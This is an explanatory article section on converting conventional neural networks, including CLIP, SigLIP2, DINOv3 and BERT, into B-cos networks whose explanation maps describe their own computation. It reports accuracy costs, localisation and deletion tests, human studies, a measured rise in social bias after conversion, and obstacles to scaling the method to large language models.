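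The last column of the table suggests that B-cos networks may be unusually sensitive to such changes. For each image, Hesse and colleagues deleted the patch whose removal did the most harm. The B-cos network lost about 38 points of accuracy and the conventional one lost 23, even though both had been trained on images with missing patches.

The same study lends some support to one part of the conversion. Removing the normalisation layers from a conventional ResNet-50 improved the deletion score of every method examined, and then removing the remaining biases improved it further for almost all of them. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 73.3% in the process. Across the study, more accurate models generally had lower deletion scores.

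In the earlier *FunnyBirds* benchmark, Hesse and colleagues avoided blank patches by generating their own images, which let them remove a wing or a beak cleanly. They designed 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They also included incomplete birds in the training set, so removing a part didn't produce an image unlike the training data. The benchmark checks whether an explanation identifies all the relevant parts, ranks them correctly, and distinguishes between classes.

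B-cos networks did better than competing methods on the same backbone, though BagNet again had the highest overall score. Every method was weak at ranking the parts by their actual effect, as in the later ImageNet results. The B-cos network also depended slightly more on background objects than expected.

Both benchmarks used B-cos networks trained from scratch. Converted networks closely resemble these in localisation, so their deletion scores may be similar too, but unlike these, converted networks keep ReLU, normalised inputs and weights of varying length. Running the ImageNet deletion test on a converted ResNet-50 would be a fairly small experiment, because the fine-tuning required for the test took Hesse and colleagues about seven hours on a standard ResNet-50.

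### What people can learn from the maps

None of these tests involved people using the explanations. Wang and colleagues asked five annotators to rate explanations of text classifications, and the B-cos explanations scored significantly higher than the alternatives. Arya and colleagues ran no comparable study for images, so it is unknown whether a converted classifier's explanations help people spot its mistakes or predict how it will classify a new image.

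A map of pixels also can't show which property of a region the network responded to. If a bird's head is bright, the network might have responded to the colour of the feathers, the shape of the beak or the texture around the eye. *FaCT* (2025) raises this objection to B-cos explanations and addresses it by training sparse autoencoders inside a classifier with B-cos layers. These small networks break a layer's activity down into a larger set of features, or concepts, of which only a few are active at once. They have no biases, so the model remains suitable for B-cos attributions. A user can then see which concepts contributed to a classification and trace each one back to the pixels that activated it.

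## Does conversion work for CLIP, for language models and at larger scale?

CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained the pair on captioned images so that a photograph and its caption have embeddings that point in similar directions. To classify an image, a user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the class whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

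Classifiers are converted and then fine-tuned on their original task, which for CLIP would mean training on a vast collection of captioned images. Arya and colleagues avoided this by training the converted image encoder, a ResNet-50, to imitate the original. Both encoders process the same batch of images, and the SigLIP loss is applied to every pair of embeddings with one from each encoder. It trains the converted encoder to make the two embeddings similar if they come from the same image and dissimilar if they don't. This requires no labels or captions. The researchers ran the training once on ImageNet and once on CC3M, a web collection about three times as large.

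The converted encoder learns to place images where the original placed them, so it works with CLIP's original text encoder. The text encoder itself stays unconverted, and the explanation treats the sentence as a fixed vector t. If t has length one, the similarity is

cos(t, W(x)x) = tᵀW(x)x / ‖W(x)x‖.

The denominator is a single number for the whole image, so the numerator determines how the similarity is divided among the pixels. A user can get a different map for the same photograph by typing a different sentence, but the maps don't show which words mattered.

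### What the converted CLIP kept

The table shows zero-shot accuracy in percent. The Text2Concept baseline takes a frozen B-cos ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and adds one linear layer that maps the network's features to CLIP embeddings.

| Test images | Original CLIP | Converted on ImageNet | Converted on CC3M | Text2Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60 | 59 | 52 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 35 |
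| Pet breeds | 86 | 83 | 80 | 69 |
| Car models | 54 | 37 | 35 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 35 | 21 | 32 | 5 |
| House numbers | 30 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Handwritten digits | 58 | 38 | 38 | 17 |

Over the benchmark's 22 sets of natural images, the original CLIP averages 51%, the two converted versions 45% and 44%, and Text2Concept 31%. The ImageNet result therefore makes conversion look better than it does across the benchmark, at least for the version trained on ImageNet pictures. Text2Concept's 2% on car models shows why converting CLIP itself is worthwhile. A network can learn to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes without learning much about what distinguishes one model of car from another, and a linear layer can't add information that the network's features lack.

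Much of the lost accuracy seems to come from a poorer match between the image features and the text embeddings. Arya and colleagues also trained linear probes on the image features, which bypasses the text encoder. Probes on the version converted on ImageNet scored 97% on handwritten digits and 66% on house numbers, compared with 98% and 65% for the original, so the features still distinguished the digits. Conversion probably also lost some information about car models, since the probe's accuracy fell from 80% to 71%.

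Training on the larger dataset, CC3M, brought no overall gain in zero-shot accuracy and took much longer. Arya and colleagues used four GPUs per run and report one to two days for CLIP on ImageNet, but 28 days for 90 epochs on CC3M with older GPUs. Elsewhere they say the CC3M training lasted 30 epochs, which would take a little over nine days at the same speed. One CC3M run therefore took between about 37 and 112 GPU-days.

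### Explaining a match with a sentence

Arya and colleagues tested the maps with the energy pointing game (EPG) on photographs from VOC, a dataset with boxes drawn around the objects. EPG is the share of positive contribution that falls inside the box. Unlike GridPG, it uses ordinary photographs, but even an uninformative map scores high when the box is large.

The converted CLIP's own maps scored noticeably higher than GradCAM on the original, but they were spread widely over the image. CLIP's ResNet ends in an attention layer that takes a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each position in the image. Arya and colleagues replaced that sum with one whose weights depend on the sentence:

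Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = cosᵖ(t, vᵢ).

Here vᵢ is the value vector at position i, and p controls how strongly the best matches dominate. If two positions have cosines of 0.3 and 0.2 with the sentence, the first gets 1.5 times the weight of the second at p = 1, about 17 times at p = 7, and about 2,200 times at p = 19. As p approaches infinity, only the best-matching position counts. High powers produced sharp, detailed maps and the best EPG scores.

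However, these sharper maps explain a reweighted sum that is computed only for the explanation, while CLIP classifies with the output of its own attention layer. The reweighted sum also selects positions because they resemble the sentence, so we should expect some improvement in localisation whatever the network does with those positions. A high p is useful for finding the cow, but the more diffuse map explains the score CLIP used.

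### Larger vision transformers

CLIP's ResNet-50 is small and old by current standards. Most recent image encoders are vision transformers, which had given the least convincing conversion results among ImageNet classifiers. *Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2024 recipe to SigLIP2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, and SigLIP2's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.1% to 61.0%. With the paper's own method, ALOE, accuracy was 77.2%.

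ALOE makes the same architectural changes and also trains the converted model to imitate the frozen original on unlabelled images, but it matches representations inside the network as well as the output. For each image, the loss sums 1 − cos(converted, original) for the final embedding and for the representations of individual image patches at one third, two thirds and the full depth of the network. Because the cosine doesn't depend on vector length, a further term keeps the size of each layer's weights close to the original, which prevents them from growing without limit in long runs.

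In an ablation on SigLIP2, matching only the final embedding gave an average linear-probe accuracy of 75.5% over the test datasets. Adding the patches of the last layer raised it to 77.9%, and adding those at two thirds of the depth raised it to 85.2%. The remaining depth added 0.2 points, and matching every layer was slightly worse. By contrast, four different loss functions gave results within about half a point of one another. The earlier approach may therefore have been weak on transformers because it gave the middle layers too little guidance.

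The size of ALOE's lead over plain conversion is less certain than the 16-point difference in zero-shot accuracy suggests. For a transformer trained with labels, *Align Once to Explain* (2026) reports plain conversion's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet as 71.8% in the main paper and 77.7% in the appendix. For DINOv3, a newer member of the DINO family, the figures are 78.9% and 73.6%. ALOE's own results differ by less than half a point between the main paper and the appendix. ALOE is clearly ahead in every comparison, but its lead on these two models could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 points.

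ALOE needs surprisingly few images. With 15,000 of them, the converted SigLIP2 reached a linear-probe accuracy of 82.8% on ImageNet, compared with 83.8% with 15 million and 84.2% for the original. In the converted CLIP, however, linear-probe accuracy sometimes barely fell when zero-shot accuracy fell a lot. Maser and colleagues compare ALOE's data with the roughly 10 billion images used to train SigLIP2, but ALOE also depends on that training, because it copies the result.

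Accuracy dropped more on tasks that depend on exact positions. In depth estimation, where a linear layer predicts each pixel's distance from the camera, the converted DINOv3's error was about a fifth higher than the original's. In *ALOE*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, rmaser recommends a second version for DINOv3 that improves depth estimation and the matching of points between images.

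On 2×2 grids, the ALOE models' maps scored 78% to 83% for localisation. The best post-hoc method on the original models, AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to transformers, scored 48% to 65%. In a deletion test, removing the image blocks that the ALOE models' maps ranked highest reduced the class probability faster than removing those ranked highest by AttnLRP or Integrated Gradients, but on SigLIP2, LIME's ranking produced the fastest drop. LIME's design suits a deletion test because it hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

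In a study reported in the appendix, 41 online participants each saw 50 images with two maps per image, and chose the map that better helped them understand the prediction. The researchers fitted a statistical model to these choices and estimate that B-cos maps would win 63.5% of comparisons with Integrated Gradients, 70.2% with AttnLRP and 85.3% with LIME. LIME came last here although it did best in the SigLIP2 deletion test. The two results aren't directly comparable because this study used DINOv3, but people may prefer one explanation while another better predicts the model's behaviour. The study also didn't ask participants to use the maps to predict anything or find an error.

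### Language models

Wang and colleagues converted BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. These models read a whole text at once and are mostly used to classify it. Unlike a pretrained image classifier, which can already do its task before conversion, pretrained BERT has learnt only general patterns of language and needs fine-tuning for each task. The researchers therefore combined conversion with fine-tuning. They made the usual B-cos changes, with B at 1.5, removed the activation function from the classification head, and then fine-tuned the model on the task. Each word or word fragment, called a token, enters the network as a vector, and the token's contribution is the sum of the contributions from that vector's entries.

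In the preprint, accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less on classifying news topics (AG News) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). On film reviews (IMDB), it fell from 94.1% to 89.9%, or about 70% more errors. The B-cos model reached its best validation result on IMDB in half as many training steps as conventional fine-tuning.

The converted model, which started from pretrained weights, was only 1.5 points more accurate on IMDB than a B-cos model that started from random weights, which reached 88.4%. Its explanations were clearly better, scoring 70.4% instead of 60.9% on SeqPG, a text version of GridPG that joins passages from different classes. Converting the model first and giving it 20 epochs of general language training before the task gave the best results of any B-cos version, with 91.8% accuracy and 76.7% on SeqPG. This version was still over two points less accurate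 than ordinary BERT and took far more training.

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues masked the tokens that an explanation ranked highest and recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability. They averaged the drop over masks covering 10% to 90% of the text, with a larger average drop indicating a more faithful explanation.

| Dataset | Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | B-cos map |
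|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.2 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| IMDB | 58.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| HateXplain | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the B-cos maps' average lead of 14.6 points over post-hoc methods applied to ordinary BERT. But the drop also depends on how sensitive a model is to masking, so it is fairer to compare explanations of the same model. When the post-hoc methods are applied to B-cos BERT, the average lead is about 9 points. The B-cos maps also had the highest SeqPG scores on AG News and HateXplain, but on IMDB a post-hoc method based on Shapley values scored 71.3% on ordinary BERT, compared with 70.3% for the B-cos map. Computing a B-cos map was at least nine times faster than any of the strong post-hoc methods and took at most an eighth of the memory.

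Five students of computer science or computational linguistics rated the explanations for 50 texts, scoring from 1 to 5 how well they understood each explanation and how much they agreed with it. Both models gave the same label to every text, so the ratings don't show whether the maps help when a model makes a mistake.

Conversion can also increase a model's social bias. In the HateXplain test set, 49.0% of the texts containing the word "black" carry a positive label. Ordinary BERT labelled 52.9% of them positive, while the B-cos models labelled 59.8% positive at B = 1, 56.9% at B = 1.5 and 73.5% at B = 2.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that high alignment pressure makes the model rely on fewer words, which fits the jump at B = 2.5. It doesn't explain the rise at B = 1, where there is no alignment pressure, so some other part of the conversion probably contributes. The maps can make such a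 shortcut easier to spot, but anyone converting a model should still compare its errors on sensitive groups before and after.

The journal version of the paper by Wang and colleagues goes beyond classifying text with BERT. It adds what they call a first exploration of converting decoder-only models, which chatbots use to write text one token at a time. Each token is a separate prediction with its own explanation map, so a 500-token answer comes with 500 maps. Many of them will highlight words the model has just written instead of the user's question.

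### What larger models would need

The largest converted models in *Align Once to Explain* are versions of SigLIP2 with roughly 400 million parameters in the image encoder. The biggest of these reached a zero-shot accuracy of 83.1%, compared with 83.5% for the original, and the gap did not grow with model size. Language models are much larger. Maser and colleagues attached a converted SigLIP2 encoder to Gemma-9B, a language model with about nine billion parameters, but did not convert the language model.

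*Align Once to Explain* used AttnLRP to trace each generated word back through Gemma, and the exact B-cos summary only for the image encoder. For the word "racket" in a description of a tennis player, the resulting map highlighted the racket. In other examples the map didn't match the word. The paper suggests three possible reasons: the model relied on a spurious association, it took the word from the text it had already written, or AttnLRP gave an unfaithful result. The map alone doesn't show which of these occurred, but an exact summary of the whole system would rule out the third.

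Converting a language model of that size would require access to its weights and enough memory for training. A method like ALOE must also run the original model alongside the copy. The data may be easier to obtain if a small amount of text is enough, as small image sets were for ALOE, but no one has yet shown this for large language models. The converted model also needs special software. According to rmaser's model card, *aloe v2 dinov3 base*, loading that model requires allowing custom code to run, and producing a map requires gradients, which deployed systems normally switch off to save memory. The original model's licence may also restrict what others can do with a converted copy.

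An organisation would then have to deploy the copy, because the copy's maps describe its own computation. Two models with almost the same accuracy can disagree on individual cases. Using the copy's maps to explain the original's decisions would be another form of post-hoc explanation.

Even a complete map of a large model would not show how the model reached its answer. The summary multiplies all the layers into one matrix, and different sets of layers can give the same product. If one network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another by 6 and then by 1, both have the summary 6. For a language model that adds 36 and 59, a map could show that both numbers contributed to the answer "95", but not whether the model carried the one or recalled the sum from its training data. The sparse autoencoders in FaCT recover some of these intermediate steps by identifying the concepts active inside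 a classifier. To study what a large model is planning or which rule it applies, researchers would need tools of that kind as well as the map.
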